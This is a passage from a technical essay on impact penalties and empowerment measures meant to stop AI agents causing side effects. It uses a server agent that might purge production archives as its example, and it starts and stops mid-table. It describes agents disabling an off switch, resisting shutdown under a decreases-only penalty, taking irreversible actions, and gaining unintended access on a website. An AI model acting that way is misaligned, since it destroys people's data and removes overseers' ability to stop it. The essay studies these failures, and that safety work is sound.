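| The present state if the agent had never acted | Inaction baseline | Operators' decisions, but no servers without maintenance |
| The state after doing nothing now | Stepwise inaction baseline | 3,640 waits |
| Later events under the rollout policy | Rollouts | None after a purge |
| The best attainable value afterwards | Every measure | None after a purge |

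The last row is the most demanding because each of the three measures assumes that the agent will act as well as possible toward the goal in question. To know how well it could restore a file after a purge, the agent must know what else it could try. A provider may be able to restore the data from its own disaster backups, as Railway did for PocketOS, but if no operator in the log has ever asked for this, the effect of asking is unknown too.

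The data can also omit options that the purge destroys. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues treated one state as unreachable from another until the agent had seen transitions connecting them. If no operator restored a file from a production archive while the log was running, this method would count no states as reachable through the archive, so deleting it would carry no penalty. Missing data can also inflate the penalty, because a state that nobody has visited has no known exits, and reaching it would look disastrous. A neural network doesn't treat unseen transitions as impossible by default, because it returns a value for every state, even one unlike any in its training data.

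### Experiments in worlds that reset

The early experiments used small simulated grids. Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties in three of them. In the first, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person. In the second, the belt carried the vase. The third was the box-pushing grid of Leike and colleagues. The agent started out acting completely at random, explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, and then ran for 1,000 episodes without exploring. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs.

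With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. With the inaction baseline, most versions led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in all three grids. The test somewhat favors the penalties, because the researchers chose the penalties' strength in each grid using the agent's hidden performance score, and a company that could measure every side effect this way would have little need for an impact penalty.

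Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grids, using 30 random auxiliary goals by default. AUP with rollouts passed all five. Relative reachability, with the inaction baseline and a penalty on decreases only, failed two: it disabled the off switch and undid its own work. An agent with no penalty failed three. In the box-pushing grid, five random goals were enough for good results, which suggests that different goals depend on the same things. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then made 20% of its choices at random for another 2,000. The agents that planned ahead had perfect models of what their actions would do.

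In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues added tasks in which the agent had to collect coins without trapping boxes. With an exact version of the future-task bonus and an inaction baseline, the agent caused no side effects or interference wherever they could run it, but the exact version ran out of memory on the task with three coins. With a neural-network approximation, the agent caused an average of 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase grid and 1.04 with three coins, compared with 1 and 3 without the bonus. If the agent had not yet tried doing nothing in some state, the method assumed that doing nothing would leave that state unchanged. On a server, this would mean assuming that a disk stops filling up when the agent does nothing.

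The largest of these tests used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells but can disturb fragile green patterns as it does so. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. The paper used one auxiliary goal, produced by a small network that compressed each screen into a single number.

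| SafeLife task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

Agents trained with a simpler penalty on any change from the initial state caused fewer side effects than AUP agents on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. On the last task, they usually wandered without earning any. Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents in their training environments, and side effects tended to rise as the number of environments grew.

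These results are several years old, and they are evidence about whether the penalties encourage the right behaviour once the agent knows what its actions do. The agents learned these effects by trying all their actions. In SafeLife, the AUP agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and then spent a million more learning its auxiliary values before the penalty took effect. If the maintenance agent chose at random among waiting, compressing and purging for 100,000 steps, it would purge about 33,000 times. Turner and colleagues noted that AUP can still make serious mistakes during training. The proof in *Conservative Agency* that the penalty converges to its correct value also assumes unlimited exploration.

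### A purge with too small a penalty

Suppose the maintenance agent has three auxiliary goals: restoring a file, freeing space and answering an audit. It has good data on waiting, but it has to use purges of test servers to estimate the value for each goal after a production purge.

| Auxiliary goal | After waiting | After a production purge (true) | After a production purge (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
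| Restore a file | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Free space | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Answer an audit | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The true AUP penalty is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.7, but the estimated penalty is (0.05 + 0.5 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.2. If the purge earns a task reward of 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 1, its estimated score is 0.3. Waiting scores 0, so the agent purges. The purge's true score is −0.2, so the agent should have waited.

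Five sixths of the estimated penalty comes from freeing space, which the company wanted, and almost none comes from the two serious losses. If the penalty counted only decreases, it would be about 0.53 with the true values and 0.03 with the estimated ones, so the agent would be even more confident in the purge.

The designer could prevent this purge by raising $\lambda$ above 2.5, whereas with the true values anything above about 0.71 would be enough. But with $\lambda$ that high, the agent would also refuse to add a new disk if doing so earned a task reward of 0.4. Adding the disk harms nothing, but it also raises the value of freeing space to 0.9, so its penalty is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17.

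Lindner and colleagues described the common practice of starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. They warned that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to causing harm. With the estimated values, lowering $\lambda$ from 3 to 2 would lead the agent to choose the purge.

### How errors enter the penalty

The estimates in this example were too close to the results from test servers. Statistical models can also pull the estimate for an action toward the average of all actions. A simple version is

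$$\hat d = \frac{n\bar d + k d_0}{n+k}$$

where $n$ is the number of records of the action, $\bar d$ their average penalty, $d_0$ the average penalty over the whole log, and $k$ the strength of the pull. This is sensible for an action with a few noisy records. For an action with no records, $n$ is zero and the estimate is simply $d_0$. If waiting has a penalty of 0, compressing 0.07 and purging a test server 0.2, the average over the 10,000 logged decisions is 0.0075. An untried purge would then look about as harmless as an average night of maintenance, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 66 to prevent it.

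Choosing the action with the best estimated score adds another error, even if the estimates are right on average. For example, an agent might consider ten untried actions, each with a task reward of 0.5 and a true penalty of 0.7. Its penalty estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each action has about a 25% chance of appearing better than waiting, which scores 0, but the chance that at least one does is about 95%. The highest of ten standard normal errors averages 1.54, so the best-looking action has an average estimated score of −0.2 + 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.26, although its true score is −0.2. The more drastic options the agent considers, the more likely it is to find one whose penalty it has badly underestimated.

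The Q-values inside the penalty contain a similar maximum. For each auxiliary goal, Q-learning moves the value of an action toward the target

$$r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for goal $i$, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over every action available there. The use of one estimate to update another is known as *bootstrapping*. Some of those actions may have no records, and the model still supplies a value for them. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) uses the term *extrapolation error* for errors that arise when the data don't match the behaviour the agent is evaluating.

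*Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) expresses this error as a recursion. In simplified form, it is

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \delta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(s',a')]$$

where $\delta$ is the new error at the current step and $\varepsilon$ the total error. With the discount factor of 0.996 from the gridworld experiments, an error in one state still has 67% of its size 100 steps earlier. If every step adds the same small error, the total is 250 times as large.

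In the server example, the agent may consider rebuilding an archive from an old index after a purge. No operator has tried this, and a neural network might estimate its value for answering an audit at 0.75. Taking the maximum over actions selects this value, so the audit appears nearly as easy after the purge as before. The error then spreads to earlier states from which the agent could purge. Errors that affect the values of purging and waiting equally cancel out in the penalty, but this error affects only the value of purging.

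*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes how such overestimates can also reinforce themselves. Neural networks tend to give similar values to similar inputs, so raising one action's value can raise the values of similar actions, including the one that was overestimated to begin with. An agent that can experiment corrects this by trying the overvalued action and seeing what happens, but here the company would lose its archives in the process.

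Being able to experiment may not completely remove extrapolation error. *For SALE* (2023) noted that researchers normally consider it a problem only for agents that learn from fixed records, but found it in its own experiments with a method that gives the network a much larger description of each action. For one simulated robot, the description grew from 8 numbers to 256. The paper hypothesizes that this makes untried actions look much more different from those in the data, so the network's guesses become less reliable.

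While these errors can hide the harm from drastic actions, the absolute value in AUP has the opposite effect on harmless ones. If an action has no effect on a goal, the true difference is zero, but any error in its estimate counts as a positive penalty. For a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}|e| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

If the two Q-values each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the average penalty is 0.11 even when the true values are equal. Adding more auxiliary goals doesn't reduce this error, because the errors are all positive and can't cancel. Restarting a monitoring service might then have an estimated penalty of 0.11 and purging a production server an estimated penalty of 0.2, when the true penalties are 0 and 0.7. Counting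 only decreases would halve the noise but would also allow the agent to resist shutdown.

Some experimental evidence suggests that poorly learned auxiliary values can lead to more side effects. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues usually found more side effects when they generated auxiliary goals from a more complex encoding of the screen. These goals were harder to learn, and the researchers suggested that inaccurate Q-values caused the increase.

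### When doing nothing is a poor comparison

Better data would not fix a penalty that makes the wrong comparison. If doing nothing would crash a car, as in the highway example, the stepwise baseline doesn't penalise the agent for spilling coffee inside it. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Similarly, if waiting would let the maintenance agent's disk fill up and corrupt the archive, the values after waiting might be 0.1, 0.4 and 0, instead of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The purge's penalty would then be only 0.17 even if the agent predicted everything correctly.

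This may be the right answer if nothing can save the archive. But if the agent could have compressed the files or called an operator, comparing the purge with waiting makes the purge look far better than it is. A better baseline for continuous tasks might be a simple policy that experts know to be safe. Lindner and colleagues thought designing one could be slow and sometimes impossible, and considered this an open problem.

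Inaction is also hard to use as a baseline in chaotic environments, where small differences grow quickly. Almost anything an agent does may eventually change the weather, and the problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting such changes. Lindner and colleagues argued that an agent able to predict them would find a large impact for every action, including ordinary movement. With a high $\lambda$, the agent would do nothing. With a low $\lambda$, it might cause real damage, because the penalty does not distinguish a different pattern of clouds from a hurricane.

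Describing the world less finely can help, for instance by tracking total demand instead of each customer. Another idea, which Lindner and colleagues took from Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities instead of two exact courses of events. The agent would estimate how much more likely its action makes a hurricane, averaging over all the other disturbances that affect the weather. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did this. Comparing probabilities would reduce the penalty for ordinary actions, but the agent would still lack the data to estimate them for an untried action.

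The size of a change also doesn't determine whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues described an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste. It could choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

An agent could also try to learn directly which changes are irreversible. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) proposed training a model to put randomly chosen observations from the agent's experience in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible change probably lies between them. For example, a vase is always intact before it is broken, whereas an agent walking back and forth passes the same places in both orders. The method needs no labels because the agent's experience is already recorded in order.

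For the maintenance agent, the useful comparison would be between servers with and without an archive. Production servers in the log always have one, so the model can't learn from them which state comes first. Test servers may be misleading, because a nightly job could rebuild their archives from sample data. The model would then classify a purge as reversible because archives disappear and return in the log. It could also wrongly classify a program upgrade as irreversible if operators never went back to the old version, even if going back takes one command.

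*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this approach for judging reversibility within a fixed time window and for using one threshold for every kind of action. Its method instead keeps a running estimate of how often the agent returns to its earlier state within a chosen number of steps, and combines this with an explicit rollback. This may work well where rollback is reliable, but the estimate comes from actions the agent has already taken. If the agent purged production data for the first time without a backup, it would have nothing to roll back to.

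### Harm that averages do not reveal

Even with plenty of data on an action, some of its harm can remain unknown. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate.

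| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who survive only because of the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who die only because of the treatment | 0% | 10% |

To measure the difference, Richens and colleagues defined harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action. For survival, the expected harm of treatment $a$ compared with no treatment is

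$$P(Y_0 = 1,\; Y_a = 0)$$

where $Y_0$ and $Y_a$ are the patient's outcomes without and with the treatment, and 1 means survival. This gives 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Because of the fundamental problem of causal inference, even a perfectly randomised trial with a million patients could not determine these numbers from survival rates.

AUP would not distinguish the treatments either, because it compares averages. With survival as the auxiliary goal, the penalty is |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.3 for both. Similarly, waiting and purging on test servers could lose the same share of needed files on average while affecting entirely different customers.

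Without knowing the causal mechanism, an analyst can still calculate a range. The harm can't exceed the share of patients who would survive untreated or the share who die when treated, so

$$P(Y_0 = 1,\; Y_a = 0) \le \min\{P(Y_0 = 1),\, P(Y_a = 0)\}$$

For both treatments, the upper limit is 20% and the lower limit is zero. Richens and colleagues suggested using the upper limit as the penalty when the true harm is unknown. This never understates the harm, but it would make treatment 1 look as dangerous as treatment 2.

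They also proved that, under mild conditions, an agent whose objective depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome will cause needless harm after some change in its environment, even if it can retrain there. With a good causal model, measuring harm to individuals can make a practical difference. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% while reducing the benefit by only 2%. However, the calculation depends on the model being right, and they acknowledged that a wrong model could still mislead agents designed to avoid harm.

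The same difficulty affects baselines in environments with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues considered a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, but it should not break the vase in the other 90% either. It can't determine from an average over all cases whether the person would knock over the vase in the current one. They suggested comparing the agent's action with inaction under the same chance events, which a simulator can do by reusing its random numbers, but they saw no clear way to do this outside a simulation.

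## How missing data distorts estimates of empowerment

An impact penalty can also work without a list of states or goals by using *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's choice of actions determines what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, and proposals now use it to limit an agent's own influence or to protect other people's.

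### Influence in bits

Suppose someone inspects a server in the morning without knowing what the agent did overnight. If the agent's choice made a difference, the inspector can infer something about it from the state of the server. *Mutual information* measures how much, in bits. For an agent that chooses action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ in state $s$, it is

$$I_p(A;S' \mid s) = \sum_a p(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{P(s' \mid s)}$$

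where $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of the next state $s'$, averaged over the agent's choices. If every action has the same effect, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is zero.

Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can produce:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p}\, I_p(A;S' \mid s)$$

Engineers call this quantity the *channel capacity*, because they treat the environment as a communication channel with actions as its input and states as its output. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two extremes. An agent whose actions do nothing has a capacity of zero bits, and one that can reliably bring about any of $N$ distinguishable states has a capacity of $\log_2 N$ bits.

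If waiting, compressing and purging each lead to a distinct outcome on the production servers, the outcome completely reveals which action the agent took. The mutual information then depends only on how often the agent chooses each action.

| Choice of actions on production servers | Wait | Compress | Purge | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 91% | 9% | 0% | 0.44 bits |
| Best mix of the two recorded actions | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 bit |
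| Best mix of all three actions | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.58 bits |

An analyst can raise the empowerment estimate from 0.44 bits to 1 bit using only the log, because it records the outcomes of waiting and compressing. The remaining 0.58 bits come from the destructive action, whose outcome is not in the log.

### Why the maximum includes actions nobody takes

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the freedom to consider every way of choosing actions the "free choice assumption". In their example, a footballer in front of an open goal could kick the ball in many directions but will kick it in only one, because the player wants to score. Empowerment as defined above counts all the directions. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the maximum as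 a way to score a state, not a prediction of what anyone will do there.

An agent's *effective empowerment* is the mutual information under the policy it follows, and its *potential empowerment* is the maximum over all policies. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the first can never exceed the second. According to *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026), controllers that use empowerment normally have one action distribution for probing what is possible and another for acting. The probing distribution may give high weight to actions the controller will never take, so the controller needs good predictions for those too.

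Wilson and colleagues call empowerment *subjective* when the agent has to estimate it from its own beliefs about what actions do. In their example, an agent in a T-shaped maze can go left, go right or look at a cue. One side has cheese and the other gives a shock. Before the agent sees the cue, it expects the same even chance of cheese or a shock on either side, so going left and going right count as a single action. Looking at the cue is a second distinguishable action, so empowerment is 1 bit. Once the cue has shown where the cheese is, all three actions have different predicted results, and empowerment rises to 1.58 bits even though the cheese hasn't moved.

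The maintenance agent could make the same kind of reduction because it doesn't know what its actions do. If it wrongly believes that a purge leaves a production server unchanged, it treats purging as equivalent to waiting, so purging adds nothing to its estimated empowerment. If it doesn't know what purging or reformatting does and predicts the same vague mix of outcomes for both, it counts them as one action. A penalty on subjective empowerment would therefore give an agent a reason not to learn what its drastic options do.

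### Penalising an agent's own influence

Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment to keep an agent out of positions where it could easily do damage. For example, a cleaning robot ideally shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. For the maintenance agent, permission to purge production servers would be the equivalent of the bucket.

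"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains why simply penalizing empowerment would not work. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment, rather than how much its actions change. Choosing whether to press a button that cuts off power to a million houses gives an agent at most one bit of empowerment. Conversely, if someone nearby writes down everything an agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even if the notes affect nothing else. For an agent managing servers, choosing between waiting and wiping every archive counts as one bit, as does choosing between waiting and restarting a monitoring service.

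A penalty on empowerment can even encourage an agent to destroy things. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of an agent that breaks a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Suppose that after a purge there is nothing left to compress or delete, so all three actions leave the server unchanged. The agent's empowerment then falls from 1.58 bits to zero, so the penalty would favour the purge. Better data would not solve this problem, since it arises even if the agent knows the effect of every action.

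### Exact calculation with a known model

If there are few states and actions and the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ are known, a computer can calculate potential empowerment exactly. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) uses the standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It begins with some probability for each action and measures how much each action's outcomes differ from the average outcome:

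$$D(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{P(s' \mid s)}$$

The algorithm then multiplies each $p(a)$ by $2^{D(a)}$, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeats. This shifts probability toward actions with distinctive outcomes. The problem is concave, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a local peak below the true maximum.

On test servers, where operators purged 1% of the time, the algorithm would move in one step from the logged frequencies to a probability of one third for each action, if the three outcomes are again distinct. On production servers, it cannot include purging until someone uses information from outside the log to add the missing row for purging to the table of probabilities.

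Researchers usually get the missing rows from a simulator. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, did this for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three rods. They simulated moves from each starting position, estimated the outcome probabilities and ran the algorithm until the estimate changed by less than a millionth of a bit. Bad moves in a puzzle do no harm, but the number of rows still grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent plans ahead.

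### Lower bounds from samples

For images, text or robots with continuous movements, such a table is out of the question. *Variational* methods train a model on samples instead and use it to calculate a lower bound on the mutual information. One of them, the Barber–Agakov bound, uses a decoder $q$ that guesses the action from its outcome:

$$I_p(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 q(a \mid s,s')\bigr]$$

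Here $H(A \mid s)$ is the entropy of the agent's choices, or how unpredictable they are. It is 0.44 bits for the logged production decisions. A perfect decoder gives the correct action a probability of 1, so the second term is zero and the bound is 0.44 bits. If the decoder gives the correct action a probability of only 0.9, the bound falls to 0.28 bits, although the agent's influence is unchanged.

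*InfoNCE*, another common method, trains a model to pick the real match for an outcome from a set that also contains decoys. Its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the set's size, so with seven decoys it can be at most 3 bits. The Donsker–Varadhan bound has no such limit, but its estimates can be extremely noisy.

A variational estimate may be lower than potential empowerment for two reasons. The variational bound may be below the mutual information for the sampled behaviour, and this mutual information may be below the maximum over all behaviour. A better decoder closes only the first gap, so on production servers it could raise the estimate to 0.44 bits at most.

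### EELMA and language-model agents

Song and colleagues developed EELMA to estimate the effective empowerment of language-model agents from transcripts of their behavior. Counting outcomes works badly for text because the same state can be worded in many ways. EELMA therefore uses a pretrained language model to convert each observation and action into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It then trains two scores with InfoNCE. One measures how well a later observation fits the current observation, and the other measures how well it fits the current observation and the action together. EELMA estimates how much the action mattered by averaging the difference between the two scores.

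Each score comes from maximising a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some bias can remain. A few of their estimates are negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

In three small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi, EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the ground truth. It also stayed accurate when descriptions were rephrased, with a typical error of 0.048 bits in the grid world, compared with 0.302 for direct counting. But the ground truth came from counting how often each action led to each later state in the logged runs. Any move the agents never made was missing from both the estimate and the ground truth, so the correlations can't show whether EELMA would have predicted its effect.

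Other results in the paper show that effective empowerment can be far from what is possible. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, the estimate in the grid world fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, even though the agent could still make all the same moves. Effective empowerment can also look high for uninteresting reasons. In a simulated customer-service task for a retailer, smaller models had higher estimates than larger ones because they invented invalid commands and got many different error messages.

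The most safety-relevant test used a shopping website whose administration panel required a login. The agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one earlier step, did this in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for entering valid credentials and −0.094 bits for invalid attempts. Song and colleagues suggested using such jumps in estimated empowerment to detect agents that gain more access than intended, without listing every kind of access beforehand.

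This could be useful for monitoring, but it relies on runs in which the agent logged in to detect the jump. GPT-4o-mini never managed to log in during its 182 runs, so its transcripts don't show what it could have done in the panel. A company that measured only that model's effective empowerment would have had no warning of what a single correct password could change.

### Potential empowerment from recorded data

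Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, try to estimate potential empowerment from a fixed set of records. Their method looks for a policy that would have more influence than the recorded behaviour:

1. The policy receives a randomly chosen number from 1 to 50, called a *skill*, and can act differently for each skill. Its influence is the mutual information between the skill and the states it later reaches.
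2. A model learns which states the policy would reach with each skill. It does so from single recorded steps, updating one estimate with another as in fitted Q-evaluation, so nobody has to run the policy.
3. The algorithm changes the policy to make the futures of different skills easier to tell apart.
4. It repeats these steps, then uses the final policy's effective empowerment as its estimate of potential empowerment.

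In the third step, the algorithm maximises

$$\mathcal{E}_\Delta(s;\pi,z) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert a - \mu(s,z)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the influence the policy $\pi$ would have if it changed how it acts in state $s$ with skill $z$. The second penalizes the distance between the recorded action $a$ and the policy's average action $\mu(s,z)$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how closely the policy must match the recorded actions.

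Garg and colleagues judged their empowerment estimates by eye, because nobody can calculate the true values in these environments. The estimates look sensible when mapped. In a maze, they are highest at junctions and low in dead ends, and for a simulated ant with a ball, they peak around the ball. Four older estimators that the team adapted to recorded data did not produce comparable maps.

With $\alpha$ ten times as large, however, the map for one of the ball datasets showed low empowerment exactly where the ball was. Nearly all the recorded ants near the ball were dribbling it, so the constraint made every skill dribble. The futures became hard to tell apart, and the position with the most options appeared to have very few. Garg and colleagues found that $\alpha$ generally had to lie within a range of about one order of magnitude, and that data with little variety required a low value.

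On production servers, a strong constraint of this kind would make all 50 skills do little except wait and compress. Suppose the constraint lets the policy purge at most 1% of the time. Even if the model predicted the outcome of a purge perfectly, the highest possible estimate would be 1.07 bits instead of 1.58.

A weak constraint lets the policy purge more often, but the model then has to predict an outcome that isn't in the data. The ant could leave the ball using movements already recorded elsewhere, and their effect would be much the same. The model for the servers would probably generalise from purges on test servers, where the effect is very different. Its estimate could also be too high, because the search favours actions whose influence the model overestimates.

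Garg and colleagues designed the estimator to guide exploration, where errors matter less than in a safety penalty. It improved learning on five of nine task-dataset combinations and did not harm it on the other four. If the estimate is too low somewhere, the agent explores less there but still collects new data. A safety penalty based on the same estimate might stay wrong until the first purge.

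### Why a lower bound is on the wrong side

A lower bound of 1 bit means that an agent has at least 1 bit of influence, but the agent could have more. A penalty on influence needs an upper bound.

Suppose the maintenance agent can request permission to purge production servers. Its potential empowerment is 1 bit without the permission and 1.58 bits with it, so a penalty on empowerment should apply to the extra 0.58 bits. But if no operator has ever used the permission, the estimate from the log is the same in both cases, and the penalty for gaining the permission is zero, however high its coefficient.

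Counting the actions gives an upper bound on empowerment without any data. An agent with $K$ actions has at most $\log_2 K$ bits of empowerment per step, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give $T \log_2 K$ for $T$ steps. For the three actions on production servers, the bound is 1.58 bits, which is also the true value, so the log and the count together narrow the answer to between 1 and 1.58 bits. The count is much less useful for an agent that can type commands. With a million possible commands, the upper bound is about 20 bits per step whether the agent is logged in as a guest or as an administrator. A penalty based on this bound would be the same in both cases, so it would give the agent no reason to remain a guest.

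A lower bound on people's empowerment can err on the safe side. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive one from how often users achieve what they were trying to do and how many possible goals a typical session satisfies, intended or not. A company could collect both numbers from its logs. If users succeed 90% of the time and each session satisfies one of four equally likely goals, the users retain at least 1.37 bits of empowerment. But if nobody in the logs tried to restore an old file, the company can't calculate a success rate for that goal.

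An analyst measures a loss by subtracting what people have left from what they had before, so using a lower bound for the earlier amount can hide the loss. Suppose a customer can do nothing, open a current file or restore an archived one, and each action has a different result. The customer has only done the first two, equally often. If someone purges the archive, effective empowerment stays at 1 bit, so the loss appears to be zero, but potential empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 1.

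### Protecting other people's options

An assistant can reduce people's options without intending to. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that help one user while a bystander is present. It defines an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, in this case one that acts at random.

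In one experiment, assistants were trained with two different objectives in 400 small grid worlds, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. Depending on the ability and the objective, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the worlds. Among assistants that could freeze the bystander, the figure was 96% for those trained to help the user reach an inferred goal and 27% for those trained to maximise the user's empowerment. In one layout, an assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

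Whether an outcome counts as disempowerment depends on the reference assistant used for comparison. In some worlds the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment relative to a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box, but not relative to an assistant that does nothing.

Yang and colleagues calculated the bystander's empowerment in a simulator by trying each possible first action equally often, followed by two random steps. Unlike EELMA's estimates, theirs therefore include first actions that the bystander never takes. They also trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but it reduced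 the user's reward. They warned that with several bystanders, the assistant might need to know unrealistically much about what each can do.

Even a correct estimate of people's empowerment can be a bad target. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot can let a person either flip seven switches that matter to none of the person's goals, or reach any one of four goals. Over three steps, the switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment and the goals about 3.7. A robot that maximises empowerment would choose the switches and leave the person unable to reach any of the goals.

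Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure power by goals. For each person $h$ and possible goal $g$, they estimate the discounted probability $C_h^g(s)$ that the person would achieve the goal if they pursued it. They combine these into the person's individual power $I_h$, and then into the power $P$ of everyone affected:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

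When $\zeta$ is above 1, one reliable option counts for more than two doubtful ones whose probabilities add up to the same total. A higher $\xi$ gives more protection to those with the least power. If $\xi$ is 3, no gain to seven other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking one person's last bit. A plain sum of empowerment, like the one Yang and colleagues tried, doesn't give the least powerful this protection.

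The objective covers options that people have not used, because every possible state of the world must belong to at least one goal. Suppose a customer can certainly open current files and save new ones, and can restore an archived file with a probability of 0.90 before a production purge and 0.10 afterwards. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, the purge reduces the customer's power from 1.49 to 1.01 bits, even if the customer has never restored anything. But if the agent uses data from test servers to estimate that the probability after the purge will be 0.85, it calculates a loss of only 0.05 bits.

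To calculate these probabilities, the agent needs a model of how the world works and a model of what people would do if they had a given goal. The second model can also have gaps. If no customer has ever wanted an archived file, the agent has no records to show whether customers would find the right menu, call support or give up. Heitzig and Potham suggest that language models could help supply the set of possible goals, since they reflect what people tend to want. The agent would then consider archive restoration, but it would still have to predict whether a restoration would succeed.

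Their paper is theoretical and analyses simplified situations in which the model is given. In one, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the agent asks for confirmation once before carrying out an irreversible command. They warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour, and lead to "wishful thinking". For this reason, the agent favours actions with higher estimated power but does not always take the one with the highest estimate.

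## Predicting untried actions with a model of how the world works

An engineer who has never seen anyone purge a production server can still predict roughly what would happen. A purge deletes the files in an archive. If the company keeps no second copy of its production archives, anyone who later needs those files won't have them. This prediction requires only facts about how the parts of the system work, and the engineer can learn each of them without records of a production purge.

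### From mechanisms to a number

Let $m$ stand for what remains of the archive after an action. Suppose a purge affects the loss only through $m$, and leaves the same thing behind on both kinds of server. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid \text{purge}, \text{production}] = \sum_m P(m \mid \text{purge})\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid m, \text{production}]$$

The engineer can't get the left side from the log, but the 60 purges of test servers show that a purge leaves an empty archive. The engineer then has to work out how much people lose when a production archive is empty. If a share $h$ of the files people later need is in the archive, and a share $c$ of those also exists elsewhere, people lose a share $h(1-c)$ of the files they need. The engineer can get $h$ from records of which files people open and $c$ from the backup catalogue.

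| | Needed files that are in the archive ($h$) | Of these, files with a copy elsewhere ($c$) | Predicted loss from a purge |
|---|---|---|---|
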